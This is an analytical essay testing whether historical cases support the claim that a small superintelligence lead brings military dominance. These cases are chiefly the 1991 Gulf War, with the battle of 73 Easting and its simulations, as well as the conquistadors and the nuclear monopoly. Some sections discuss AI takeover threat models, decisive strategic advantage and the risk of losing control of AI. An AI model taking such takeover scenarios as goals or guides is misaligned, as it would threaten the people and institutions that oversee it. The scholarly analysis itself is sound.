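# Historical analogies for rapid military dominance from a small AI lead

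## How a small AI lead is supposed to become military dominance

Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that the first country to build superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could gain overwhelming military power over countries only slightly behind it. They base this partly on the American-led campaign against Iraq in 1991, the conquests of Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru, Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In their view, a limited lead in each case gave one side power far out of proportion to its size or head start.

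Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of the claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay on where he expected AI to go over the following decade. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He has since founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that a superintelligence lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves fast enough.

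### The argument in steps

Aschenbrenner's military claim comes at the end of a longer forecast. He expected AI systems to be able to do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Companies could then set hundreds of millions of copies to work on AI research, and he thought those copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency had been growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so a decade of progress would be a gain of about 100,000 times. He expected this to produce superintelligence by the end of the decade. In the 2030s, billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on all other fields, including weapons.

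He illustrates the pace by compressing the military advances of the twentieth century into several years. In this version, armies go from horses, rifles and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles in a couple more, and to stealth and precision strike a couple of years after that. Precision strike means finding targets with sensors and hitting them with guided weapons, linked by communications and command systems. The coalition had this capability in the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq did not.

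Taken apart, the argument runs like this:

1. One country has an AI lead of one to three years. The AI lead is the calendar time by which one side has a given level of AI before its rival does.
2. Superintelligence multiplies the pace of weapons research. The speed-up factor is the number of years of ordinary weapons development completed in one calendar year with the help of AI.
3. The leader therefore gains a military-technology lead of 20 to 30 years, counted in years of ordinary weapons development.
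4. Leads of that size have produced dominance before.
5. The leader builds the new weapons, and trains people or machines to use them, before the rival finds an effective answer.

History bears most directly on the claim that leads of 20 or 30 years have produced dominance. Researchers can check how large the gap was in the 1991 Gulf War and whether the gap or something else decided the outcome. Past wars also show how long armies took to turn an invention into a trained force and how long their opponents took to adapt. But those timescales depended on human engineers and human-run factories, and Aschenbrenner expects machines to replace both.

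None of the winners on the list got ahead by speeding up its own weapons research tenfold. Spanish steel and gunpowder came from centuries of ordinary Old World development, and the coalition's equipment came from decades of ordinary defence spending. The Gulf War can show how much advantage a technological lead of 20 or 30 years gives, but it is not evidence that AI would create such a lead.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technology races between the superpowers, from the fission bomb to missiles with several warheads, and estimated that the leader was ahead by anything from about one month to about five years. An AI lead of one to three years falls within that range, but Aschenbrenner thought it could be lost. He considered security at American AI companies so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained systems themselves.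 He also wanted the leader to spend some of its lead on safety, for instance by delaying six months in the middle of the most rapid progress. That delay would reduce a one-year lead to six months, and espionage would shorten it further.

### What the arithmetic requires

Getting from calendar years to weapons years is a multiplication:

military-technology lead = AI lead × speed-up factor

Aschenbrenner's claim implies a speed-up factor of between about 7 (three years become 20) and 30 (one year becomes 30). The two ends of that range are very different forecasts about what AI can do for a weapons programme.

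| AI lead | Factor needed for a 20-year gap | Factor needed for a 30-year gap | Gap at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | 120 | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 40 | 60 | 5 years |
| 1 year | 20 | 30 | 10 years |
| 2 years | 10 | 15 | 20 years |
| 3 years | about 7 | 10 | 30 years |

His own estimate of the pace is towards the low end. A century of military advances in less than a decade implies a factor of a little over 10. The replayed century compresses the 77 years from the trenches of 1914 to the Gulf War into three steps of a couple of years each, or about six years in total, which implies a factor of about 13. At that pace, a lead of two or three years reproduces the gap he sees between the coalition and Iraq. A one-year lead yields a gap of only ten years, perhaps 13, and the 1991 war cannot show whether a gap half as wide would have produced the same rout.

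(The multiplication also flatters the leader a little. The rival's weapons improve by a year for every year that passes, so strictly the AI lead should be multiplied by the speed-up factor minus one, and a two-year lead at a factor of 10 comes to 18 years.)

For a lead of months, the required factors become enormous. Aschenbrenner defends that version of the claim by arguing that a few months separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, rather than by multiplication. Bostrom had worked through a similar case ten years earlier. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. A rival that started six months later would not reach the point of self-driven improvement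 until month 15, so a six-month lead is enough to give the leader a qualitatively more capable AI.

The leader would also use such a system differently from the way the Gulf War was fought. Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that shuts down the rival's armed forces, swarms of small drones that threaten every opposing leader with death, and engineered diseases. None of this needs a generation's lead in tanks and aircraft, and hacking needs hardly any manufacturing. The 1991 victory is therefore poor evidence for the months version, even if it supports the years version.

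His case has a third strand, which is about quantity. Robots that build robot factories would let the leader outproduce everyone, with "billions of drones" and millions of missile interceptors. In the Gulf War chapter he has growth reaching tens of percent a year. Suppose the leader grows at 30% and the rival at 3%, starting level. After three years the leader's economy is twice the size of the rival's, and after ten years about ten times. At those rates sheer output takes most of a decade to become overwhelming, well beyond a lead of one to three years. (Elsewhere in the essay he allows for several doublings in a single year, and then it would be quick.)

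Aschenbrenner's most ambitious claim is that a lead of a couple of years could let its owner disarm a nuclear power. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and mass-produced interceptors would stop any remaining missiles. Nobody's list of precedents includes a war in which one side disarmed a nuclear power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and neither did the Soviet Union before 1949. This is a large gap in the historical evidence, because he has in mind a contest between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

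### Winning a war and dominating the world

Aschenbrenner writes of a "decisive military advantage". *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a decisive *strategic* advantage. The change matters because the second phrase is Bostrom's, as Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, and Bostrom defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

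Decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar, and the bar changes over time. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. A country might be able to destroy its enemies and still be far from ruling them, since domination may require being able to withstand any present or future attack.

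Several kinds of military success fall short of Bostrom's definition. Winning a battle leaves the enemy able to fight the next one. Winning a limited war forces the enemy to give up something specific, usually territory, but leaves its government in power. Conquering a state replaces its government with the winner's but leaves every other state in place. The coalition of 1991 won a limited war when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Cortés conquered an empire, but the Spanish crown still had rivals all over Europe. Among the precedents, only the American nuclear monopoly comes close to Bostrom's definition, and Bostrom said only that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage then, or been in a position to get one.

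Even if superintelligence would win wars the way the coalition won the Gulf War in 1991, it would not necessarily bring world domination. That would require something else, such as a leader willing to fight one war after another, or opponents who surrender after seeing the first.

### Who uses which precedent

The first analogy was the nuclear monopoly, which Bostrom discussed in 2014 as a rough parallel for a project that has a decisive strategic advantage and must choose whether to use it. The conquistadors appeared the same year in an online reading group on his book (Katja Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), in an exchange that contained most of the arguments in the later dispute. A commenter, Joshua Fox, offered Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a few hundred men with superior technology conquering large empires, and said that two such cases made a fluke unlikely. Others replied that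 the Spaniards had taken leaders hostage, brought diseases to which they were immune, and recruited many local rebels.

*Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) built a full argument on these cases and added the Portuguese one. Afonso, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had carried out a plan to control the ports of the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo was interested in how little technical superiority the conquerors had, and he inferred that cunning and experience explained much of their success.

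Aschenbrenner draws on all of them, and links to Kokotajlo's post, but he uses them to make different points. He uses the Gulf War to illustrate what one country could do to another. In an earlier chapter, he cites Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso as examples of tiny groups bringing down huge states, to support his claim that whoever controls superintelligence could overthrow the American government. He thinks only nuclear weapons are a large enough comparison. Elsewhere, he likens the contest to a modern military fighting a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets, a gap of more than a hundred years. These four advantages differ in size and kind, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

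In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) share Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but they oppose racing to build it. If the advantage is that large, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy at home. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it can trust the other to do the same, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Weak historical precedents for such an advantage would therefore reduce the support for both their warning and Aschenbrenner's call to win the race.

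### A yardstick for the precedents

The size of a lead means little without knowing how long its owner had to use it. Pimpale comes close to this point by asking, of any proposed route to world domination, what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the superintelligence, and what could counter it. The three terms that follow were created to compare the historical cases, and none of the authors above uses them.

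Fielding time is the time from a technical breakthrough to a force large and trained enough to decide a war. Answer time is the time from the same breakthrough until the opponent has an effective answer, by copying the weapon, countering it or sheltering from it. Anything an opponent does to blunt a weapon counts as a countermeasure, whether that is dispersal, digging in, decoys, jamming or imitation. The usable window is the difference:

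usable window = answer time − fielding time

If the result is positive, it is how long the leader can exploit its advantage.

Suppose that in January 2030 country A works out how to make drones that coordinate without radio. A needs 18 months to build the factories, produce the drones and train the units, while country B needs 30 months to develop a defence. A then has a 12-month window, from July 2031 to July 2032, in which it can win a war it could not have won before. But if B discovers that netting and cheap decoys work well enough, and has them everywhere within 12 months, its defence is ready six months before A's drones are. The drones may still be worth having, but B is never helpless, even though A's technical lead is the same size in both cases.

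A rival that can only copy, B, has to reach the breakthrough itself, which takes about as long as the AI lead, and then needs its own fielding time. If B builds as fast as A, the two fielding times cancel and the usable window equals the AI lead, however slow the factories are. This weakens the objection that robots and production lines will lag behind the software. Aschenbrenner grants that they might cause "a few years of delay", but a delay of equal length on both sides doesn't change the window.

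B can respond without waiting for factories to build new weapons. It can dig in and disperse its forces with the equipment it has, or steal the leader's designs. It can also sabotage or bomb the data centres while the leader's new weapons are still being designed, and a government that believed Aschenbrenner about the stakes would have good reason to try. Against such a rival, every month the leader takes to field its weapons leaves it one month less to use its advantage.

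This leaves four questions about each precedent. How large was the winner's lead, measured in years of weapons development or, where weapons cannot be dated that way, by what the winner could do that its opponent could not? How long was the fielding time, counted from the breakthrough rather than the first shot? How did the opponent respond, and how soon did the response work? Did the winner end up with a battlefield, a concession, a conquered state, or something closer to control of the world?

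## The 1991 Gulf War and why it was so one-sided

The Gulf War fits Aschenbrenner's claim better than any other precedent. Two large modern armies fought, and the one with much newer equipment won within weeks, with far fewer casualties than in any published forecast. There are also enough records to check whether the equipment was the reason it won.

### From invasion to ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the coalition won seven months later, according to *The Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, the Pentagon's final report to Congress. There was hardly any fighting for most of those seven months.

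In the first five and a half months, the United States and its allies shipped an army to Saudi Arabia, and Iraq did nothing to stop them. In November President George H. W. Bush ordered more troops to the region so that the coalition could attack as well as defend. By mid-January more than 425,000 Americans were there.

The bombing began on 17 January 1991 and lasted 38 days before the ground attack. Coalition aircraft crippled Iraq's air defences at the start, then bombed the army and its supply lines day and night. In three weeks they knocked out 33 of the 36 bridges on Iraqi supply routes, and weekly shipments to the front fell from 20,000 tons to 2,000. Meanwhile, the coalition moved more than 200,000 troops far west into the Saudi desert. Iraq did not detect the move because it had lost control of the air on the first day, according to GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department collection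 of records on the war.

The Iraqi army stood in three layers: 26 divisions of conscript infantry at the border, nine mechanised divisions of better quality behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's best troops, well to the rear. On 24 February, US Marines attacked the border defences near the coast while the main force swung round from the west. The conscripts surrendered in large numbers, including the remnants of one company who surrendered to a newspaper reporter.

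By 26 February coalition troops had reached Kuwait City. The main American armoured force, VII Corps, ran into Republican Guard and other heavy divisions that had moved across its path to protect the Iraqi retreat. Those divisions fought back, but VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 of their tanks. Its own losses were no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire and 47 dead. Bush stopped the war after 100 hours of ground fighting.

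### Checking the numbers

Aschenbrenner describes a more even contest than the one that took place. The political scientist John Mueller re-examined the wartime figures in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995), as did Stephen Biddle in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Biddle was then a military analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. Both scholars drew on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study that the US Air Force commissioned. In the table, the ranking, the early troop numbers and the Iraqi death toll come from Mueller. The Iraqi tank losses are an estimate by US Central Command, which ran the war, and the other figures on the right are Biddle's.

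| | The essay's figure | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Size of Iraq's armed forces | Fourth-largest army in the world | Sixth at best |
| Troops when the bombing began | The coalition barely matched Iraq, or had fewer | 605,000 coalition, at most 336,000 Iraqi |
| Troops when the ground war began | (no separate figure) | Up to 795,000 coalition, 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqi |
| Coalition dead | 292 | 240, of whom 148 were American |
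| Iraqi dead | 20,000 to 50,000 | Probably a few thousand |
| Coalition tanks lost | 31 | 15 |
| Iraqi tanks lost | Over 3,000 | About 3,800 |

The largest error concerns troop numbers, and the coalition's commanders made it first. Their intelligence staff identified 42 or 43 Iraqi divisions and estimated that they had about 545,000 men. But many of the divisions were well below strength, and Washington had forbidden reconnaissance flights over Iraq and Kuwait for fear of starting the war early. At the end of the war, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, told reporters that Iraq had outnumbered him by at least three to two. A year later, a congressional committee estimated that Iraq had as few as 183,000 troops when the ground war began (Los Angeles Times, *Study Finds Iraq Troop Strength Overestimated*, 1992).

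Most of the missing men had deserted, but sources disagree about when. American officials estimated in March 1991 that 200,000 had fled during the bombing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bombing Caused 200,000 Iraqi Troops to Desert, U.S. Estimates*. Mueller thinks most left before the bombing began. The Iraqi army often gave soldiers a week at home for every three or four at the front, and many never came back. The survey's figures support his view. If Iraq had at most 336,000 men in the theatre in January and at least 200,000 in late February, it lost at most 136,000 during the bombing from all causes, including death.

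The coalition outnumbered Iraq by nearly two to one when the war began and by almost four to one when its ground troops attacked. Aschenbrenner argues that the victory was more impressive because attackers normally need three or five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. But the coalition had roughly that advantage across the whole theatre. His point holds up better for individual battles, since in some of the hardest fighting the attackers did not outnumber the defenders, and in one case they were outnumbered.

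The other corrections matter less. Aschenbrenner's total of 292 coalition dead probably includes accidents, and Biddle's 240 is the better figure for combat losses. Nobody knows how many Iraqis died, partly because Schwarzkopf refused to count bodies, but Mueller's estimate is far below Aschenbrenner's range.

By the survey's figures, bombing destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre and left about 2,000, so Iraq must have started with around 3,850. A total loss of "over 3,000" is plausible, but 3,800 is hard to believe because almost no tanks would have escaped, and part of the army's strength did get away. Bombing had already destroyed half or more of the lost tanks in the weeks before the 100-hour ground war, which the essay leaves out.

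Even so, the coalition's losses were unusually low, at fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle calculates that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland in 1939 or France in 1940. The best published forecast overestimated casualties by a factor of three, and most overestimated them by more than a factor of ten.

### The case for technology

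The coalition's equipment gave it an advantage at every stage of the war. On the first night, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles hit command posts and telephone exchanges in Baghdad while the city's air defences were still working. Other aircraft disabled the radars and missile sites, and after that the coalition could fly almost anywhere. It flew more than 100,000 sorties and lost 38 fixed-wing aircraft. By the time the ground war started, the bombing had destroyed almost half of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre, about 30% of the armoured troop carriers and nearly 60% of the artillery.

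The American M1A1 tank had thermal sights, which pick out warm objects in darkness, dust or smoke. With them, its crew could see at least 1,600 metres further in a sandstorm than an Iraqi crew could. Its gun could destroy a tank with the first shot at 3,000 metres. Satellite navigation let whole divisions cross roadless desert, while Iraqi units nearly always stayed close to roads and tracks for fear of getting lost.

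There is also a historical argument that the coalition's equipment mattered. Badly led and badly trained armies had lost many wars before 1991, but none of the winners had suffered such light losses. Since poor soldiering was nothing new, it cannot by itself explain an unprecedented result, but the coalition's weapons were new and could help explain it.

Biddle accepts that last point, but he found that better equipment did not correspond to lower losses. The Marines fought mainly in M60A1 tanks of 1960s design, nearly all without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, both in number and as a share of their force. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s had almost always lost to Americans playing an enemy with older Soviet equipment.

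(The Marines' tanks also make it hard to put a single number on the lead. The Republican Guard's T-72s were a newer design than the M60A1, while Iraq had nothing like a stealth aircraft. Aschenbrenner's 20 to 30 years may be a fair guess for aircraft and sensors, but it does not describe the whole army.)

The air campaign alone cannot explain the low losses either. It left about 2,000 Iraqi tanks in working order, and by Biddle's most cautious count at least 600 of them fought back, along with 600 other armoured vehicles. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. In 1967 an Arab force of 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At the same rate, the Iraqis who fought in 1991 would have destroyed at least 160 coalition vehicles, but they destroyed about 40.

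Mueller has a simpler explanation. He thinks the Iraqis did not want to fight, that whatever will they had was mostly gone before the first bomb fell, and that the war showed how easy it is to overrun an army without effective leadership, planning or morale. This describes the conscripts at the border well, but not the Republican Guard. The best evidence on the Guard comes from a battle on 26 February.

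### The battle of 73 Easting

The Battle of 73 Easting is named after a map line in an almost featureless stretch of desert. The US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was advancing through a sandstorm ahead of VII Corps, with orders to find the Republican Guard's main position and keep the troops there from moving until heavier units arrived. At about four in the afternoon, its leading troop of nine tanks and twelve Bradley fighting vehicles, under Captain H. R. McMaster, ran into that position and attacked at once. In about 40 minutes, the troop destroyed 37 T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles.

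Two neighbouring troops did much the same. Together the three troops, with 68 armoured vehicles, overran an entire Iraqi brigade. The Iraqis kept firing as American tanks drove past, and some infantry hid until the tanks had gone by, then shot at them from behind. After dark the Iraqis counterattacked in several waves. They lost 113 armoured vehicles and about 600 men killed or wounded. The Americans lost one Bradley and one soldier to Iraqi fire, and probably a second vehicle to friendly fire.

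These Iraqis were willing to fight, but according to Biddle they made mistakes that no Western army would have made:

- They did not dig their tanks in. They piled sand around them on the surface, which could not stop a tank shell and showed the Americans where to aim from thousands of metres away. They also laid hardly any mines and dug no ditches to slow an attack.
- They did not combine their forces. The counterattack had almost no artillery support, and nobody scouted the American position first.
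- Their lookouts gave no warning. A one-word radio message would have done, or an agreement that silence from an outpost meant an attack, but the main force heard nothing. A captured lieutenant said that he first knew of the attack when the turret blew off the tank next to him.

Coalition air power made the third mistake much worse. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews knew that aircraft targeted tanks, so they stayed out of their tanks as much as they could. When the first shells landed, many crews thought it was another air raid and ran to the shelters. In one sector, the Americans noticed no return fire until 18 minutes after first contact. This may explain why the Marines did so well with old tanks. They estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on their front were empty.

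Biddle explains the war's outcome by the interaction between new weapons and the skill of each side. A thermal sight helps a great deal against a tank sitting on the surface but very little against one that is properly dug in below ground. Bombing drives crews out of their tanks, but they can get back in if someone warns them of an attack. The attackers also need skill to notice such openings and use them before the enemy recovers. In his view, the Iraqis made a great many mistakes, and the new weapons made those mistakes far more damaging.

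### Fighting the battle again by computer

Biddle could test this idea because the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Army and a Pentagon research agency had reconstructed 73 Easting vehicle by vehicle, using surveys of the ground and interviews with the soldiers. Analysts could change one feature of the battle and rerun it in Janus, an Army combat simulation. The base run reproduced the battle with both Iraqi errors (poor positions and no warning), and the Americans lost two vehicles, close to the real result. Seven other runs changed the coalition's technology, the Iraqi errors or the American formation.

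| Run | American side | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Full technology | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| A | Full technology | Neither | Almost 50 |
| B | Full technology | No warning | 5 |
| C | Full technology | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| E | No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| F | No thermal sights, no air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
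| G | Full technology, strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

The most striking result is Run A, in which the Americans kept all their technology and skill but still lost more than 70% of their vehicles once the Iraqis dug in properly and had warning. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The thermal sights lost most of their value because Iraqi tanks stayed entirely below ground until their own crews could see a target, and by then the range was short.

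The runs also show that it makes little sense to divide the result into a share from technology and a share from skill, because the effect of each depended on the other. With thermal sights, the Americans lost about two vehicles whether or not the Iraqis had warning. Without the sights, warning raised American losses from 16 to 39.

Run A calls for caution because Janus gives every soldier American standards of gunnery and maintenance unless the analyst specifies otherwise. Removing the two errors therefore produced something close to an American brigade in Iraqi vehicles. The Army also ran a version in which the Iraqi tanks were only partly below ground, with their turrets exposed, and got results much closer to runs B and C. The heavy American losses in run A therefore depend on a very good defence, and a moderately good one would have achieved little.

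Biddle concluded that technology worked like a wedge, driving skilled and unskilled armies further apart while changing little between two skilled ones. He warned the Pentagon against paying for new weapons by cutting training. He also allowed that future weapons might change this. (In 2004 he tested a broader version of the argument statistically on a larger set of wars.)

### The dispute over Biddle's explanation

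*International Security*, which had published the article, printed three replies to it in 1997. Biddle answered them briefly there and at full length in a separate paper, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997).

Daryl Press argued that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either its technology or its skill would have been enough. As evidence that skill was enough, he cited the Iraqi counterattack near the Burqan oil field, which lightly equipped Marines repelled without loss. For technology, he cited a battle at Wadi al Batin, where the Iraqis fired at American tanks from close range but, he said, could not get through their armour.

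Biddle replied that Burqan was a poor test because the Marines were mostly defending, which normally brings far fewer losses than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al Batin the Iraqis were still terrible shots. At least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between four and 11 hits at point-blank range, yet Iraqi fire knocked out four M1A1s, whose side and rear armour was much thinner than their front armour. A skilled enemy would have aimed for the sides. In the Second World War, about 70% of German hits on American Sherman tanks were to the side or rear.

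Those answers seem right about the two battles, but Press and Biddle were also asking different questions. Biddle wanted to explain why coalition losses were so low, and Press why the war was one-sided, a class in which he also put Israel's 1967 victory. Biddle agreed that superior skill alone had given Israel a one-sided result in 1967, but at more than ten times the coalition's loss rate. He also stressed that he was explaining American casualties, not who won.

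For the argument about AI, who won the war matters more than how many lives the winner lost. A government considering using a military lead would care whether it would lose 240 lives or 10,000, but it might go ahead in either case. Forecasters in 1990 already expected the coalition to win and were wrong only about its casualties. The coalition had almost four times as many troops in the theatre as Iraq, and it controlled the air. Even a much better Iraqi army would probably have lost, though more slowly and after killing far more coalition troops.

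Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts criticized Biddle on different grounds. They thought the air campaign had left the Iraqi army blind and unable to move, so the units that survived no longer mattered. They stressed "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening around it, and complained that Biddle had based a theory on a simulation of one short battle. Thomas Keaney also gave air power most of the credit and considered 73 Easting atypical. All three blamed the bombing for much of the Iraqi incompetence that Biddle described.

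Biddle answered that the simulation took up only eight of his 40 pages, and that the rest of the force facing VII Corps had met the same fate along a front of more than 80 kilometres. After the ground war began, the supposedly paralysed Iraqis had moved about five divisions into VII Corps' path. They had been just as clumsy in their war with Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious air threat. Bombing can explain why a crew was not in its tank, but it is a poor explanation for why engineers did not know how to dig a tank in. But the critics have a point about the ground troops because, as Biddle himself had said, far fewer Iraqi crews would have been in shelters when the Americans arrived if the Americans had not had command of the air.

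In the 1997 reply, Biddle suspected that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment if they had used it just as unskillfully. On this view, the lethality of the coalition's weapons mattered, but Iraq's weapons did not have to be worse. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example is weak evidence about the value of a 20-year lead, because the coalition could have won with as few losses without one. But Biddle also wrote that gross inferiority would be disabling in any period, and that nobody could call a hundred years of weapons development irrelevant. His argument therefore applies less to a leader who makes a century of military progress in a decade.

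### What Iraq tried

A few of Iraq's countermeasures worked for a while. The most successful was firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel from mobile launchers. Schwarzkopf considered the missiles militarily insignificant, but Washington feared that they would bring Israel into the war, so the coalition devoted what Mueller calls tremendous resources to hunting the launchers. Iraq was still firing Scuds on 25 February, three days before the war ended.

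Dispersal and sand walls also gave the Republican Guard some protection from the air. It lost less than 24% of its tanks to the bombing, half the average for the theatre. The coalition's airmen responded within weeks by changing tactics. Andrews, an American officer, describes in a study of the air campaign how they moved aircraft closer to the front, used cockpit video to check what they had hit, and sent F-111s and F-15Es after individual tanks, a practice they called "tank plinking". He credits them with critically weakening the two Guard divisions that stood and fought, but the survey's figure for tank losses suggests that those divisions still had most of their armour.

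Iraq's communications held up better than its army. Fibre-optic lines and computerised switching kept the national network running after the coalition bombed the central exchanges, and the list of communications targets grew from 56 to almost 150 as planners looked for links whose loss would disable it. On 25 February Saddam Hussein could apparently still order his troops in Kuwait to withdraw. Publicity about civilian deaths also helped him. On 13 February American aircraft bombed a Baghdad bunker where civilians were sheltering, killing 200 to 300 of them by Iraq's count. After pictures appeared on television, Schwarzkopf reviewed every target in the city centre himself, and attacks on leadership sites fell sharply for a week.

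The air defences were less resilient. Iraq pulled its SA-6 missiles back to protect important sites, which left front-line troops without its best anti-aircraft missile. Its 8,000 or so anti-aircraft guns reportedly operated independently of the central system. Iraq had also captured American-made HAWK missiles in Kuwait but lacked the expertise to use them, according to From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*.

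On the ground, Iraq twice took the initiative. At the end of January it attacked across the Saudi border and occupied the town of Khafji, probably to draw the coalition into a ground battle before the bombing had worn down its forces. A month later it counterattacked at Burqan. Both attacks surprised the coalition, and Iraqi units got into position for each without serious losses from the air. The coalition then defeated both attacks and inflicted heavy losses.

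Iraq probably suffered more from what it failed to do. It did not attack Saudi Arabia's ports and airfields while the coalition was still unloading, when a few months' delay might have mattered. The Republican Guard also did not dig its tanks properly into the ground or arrange for its outposts to report. These tasks required a well-trained army rather than new technology, and Iraq could not create one in the seven months it had. Later opponents of the United States, who had years to study the war, hid from American weapons much more effectively.

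### What the coalition won

The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and in April 1991 the United Nations Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire. The decision to stop after 100 hours let part of the Iraqi army escape. Mueller notes that this decision is usually considered the main mistake of the war, and he thinks exaggerated reports of Iraqi deaths contributed to it.

Saddam Hussein still had enough troops to crush uprisings in the Kurdish north and the Shia south that spring, and he ruled until a second war removed him in 2003.

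## The two decades it took to build the force that fought in 1991

The fighting against Iraq in 1991 lasted six weeks, but work on the weapons that won it had begun in the mid-1960s. American planners wanted to hit small, well-defended targets in North Vietnam, and later to stop a Soviet tank army in Germany without using nuclear weapons. Much of the equipment that reached Saudi Arabia in 1990 came from work on those two problems.

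### Laser-guided bombs and the Thanh Hoa bridge

The Thanh Hoa bridge, about 110 kilometres south of Hanoi, carried supplies towards the war in South Vietnam. American pilots began attacking it in 1965. In one early raid, 46 aircraft dropped about 300 bombs with little effect. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown 871 sorties (flights by individual aircraft) against it and lost 11 planes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the bridge was still standing.

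The solution came from a small project. In 1964 Joe Davis, a colonel at an Air Force weapons laboratory in Florida, saw a demonstration of the laser, then four years old. Max Boot, in American Heritage's *From Saigon to Desert Storm*, describes how Davis flew with a handheld film camera to prove that a beam from a cockpit could stay on one spot on the ground. Davis then paid Texas Instruments $99,000 to develop a guidance system, from funds he could spend without going through the Pentagon's purchasing bureaucracy. One aircraft shone a laser at the target, and a second dropped a bomb that steered itself towards the reflected light.

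The first tests, in April 1965, went poorly. The Air Force tried an improved version in combat in 1968, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a study for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for risky long-term research. The production model, Paveway, was a kit that fitted onto an ordinary bomb and cost a few thousand dollars. In 1972 and 1973, 48% of the Paveways dropped around Hanoi and Haiphong were direct hits, compared with 5.5% of the unguided bombs dropped there a few years earlier. The average miss shrank from 136 metres to seven.

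Laser-guided bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge in the spring of 1972. Boot contrasts the 871 sorties that failed with the 14 jets that succeeded, which is broadly fair, but the numbers are uncertain. A wire report from that June, Pacific Stars and Stripes' *Smart Bombs Wrecking Red Supply Routes* (1972), reported more than 1,000 earlier attackers and 30 lost aircraft, followed by a successful raid by 16 Phantom fighter-bombers on 12 May. The Air Force Historical Foundation credits 12 Phantoms on 27 April, only eight of them carrying laser-guided bombs. Probably the April raid damaged the bridge and the May raid dropped a span into the river. The size of the new bombs also helped. Some weighed 3,000 pounds, as Air University notes, while the guided missiles of 1965 had been too small to do much harm to a heavy bridge.

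Cutting the bridges did not stop the traffic. The North Vietnamese crossed the rivers by ferry and pontoon bridge, usually at night, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *Operation Linebacker I*. The United States used 28,000 Paveways in South-East Asia, but guided weapons made up only 0.2% of the munitions it dropped there. North Vietnam won the war three years after the bridge fell.

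### The 1973 war and the offset strategy

Guided bombs reduced the number of aircraft needed to destroy a target, but did not reduce the number needed to protect the attackers. When 16 Phantoms attacked the Paul Doumer Bridge in Hanoi in 1972, 27 other aircraft protected them: eight more Phantoms dropped chaff (strips that clutter enemy radar), four aircraft jammed the radars, and 15 attacked the radars that guided missiles.

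The war of October 1973 made the problem look much worse. Israel had good pilots and some of the best American aircraft, yet it lost more than 100 of them in 18 days, largely to Soviet-made air defences. Only ground troops disabled Egypt's missile batteries, late in the war. At the same loss rate, a war against the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies would have destroyed NATO's air forces within weeks.

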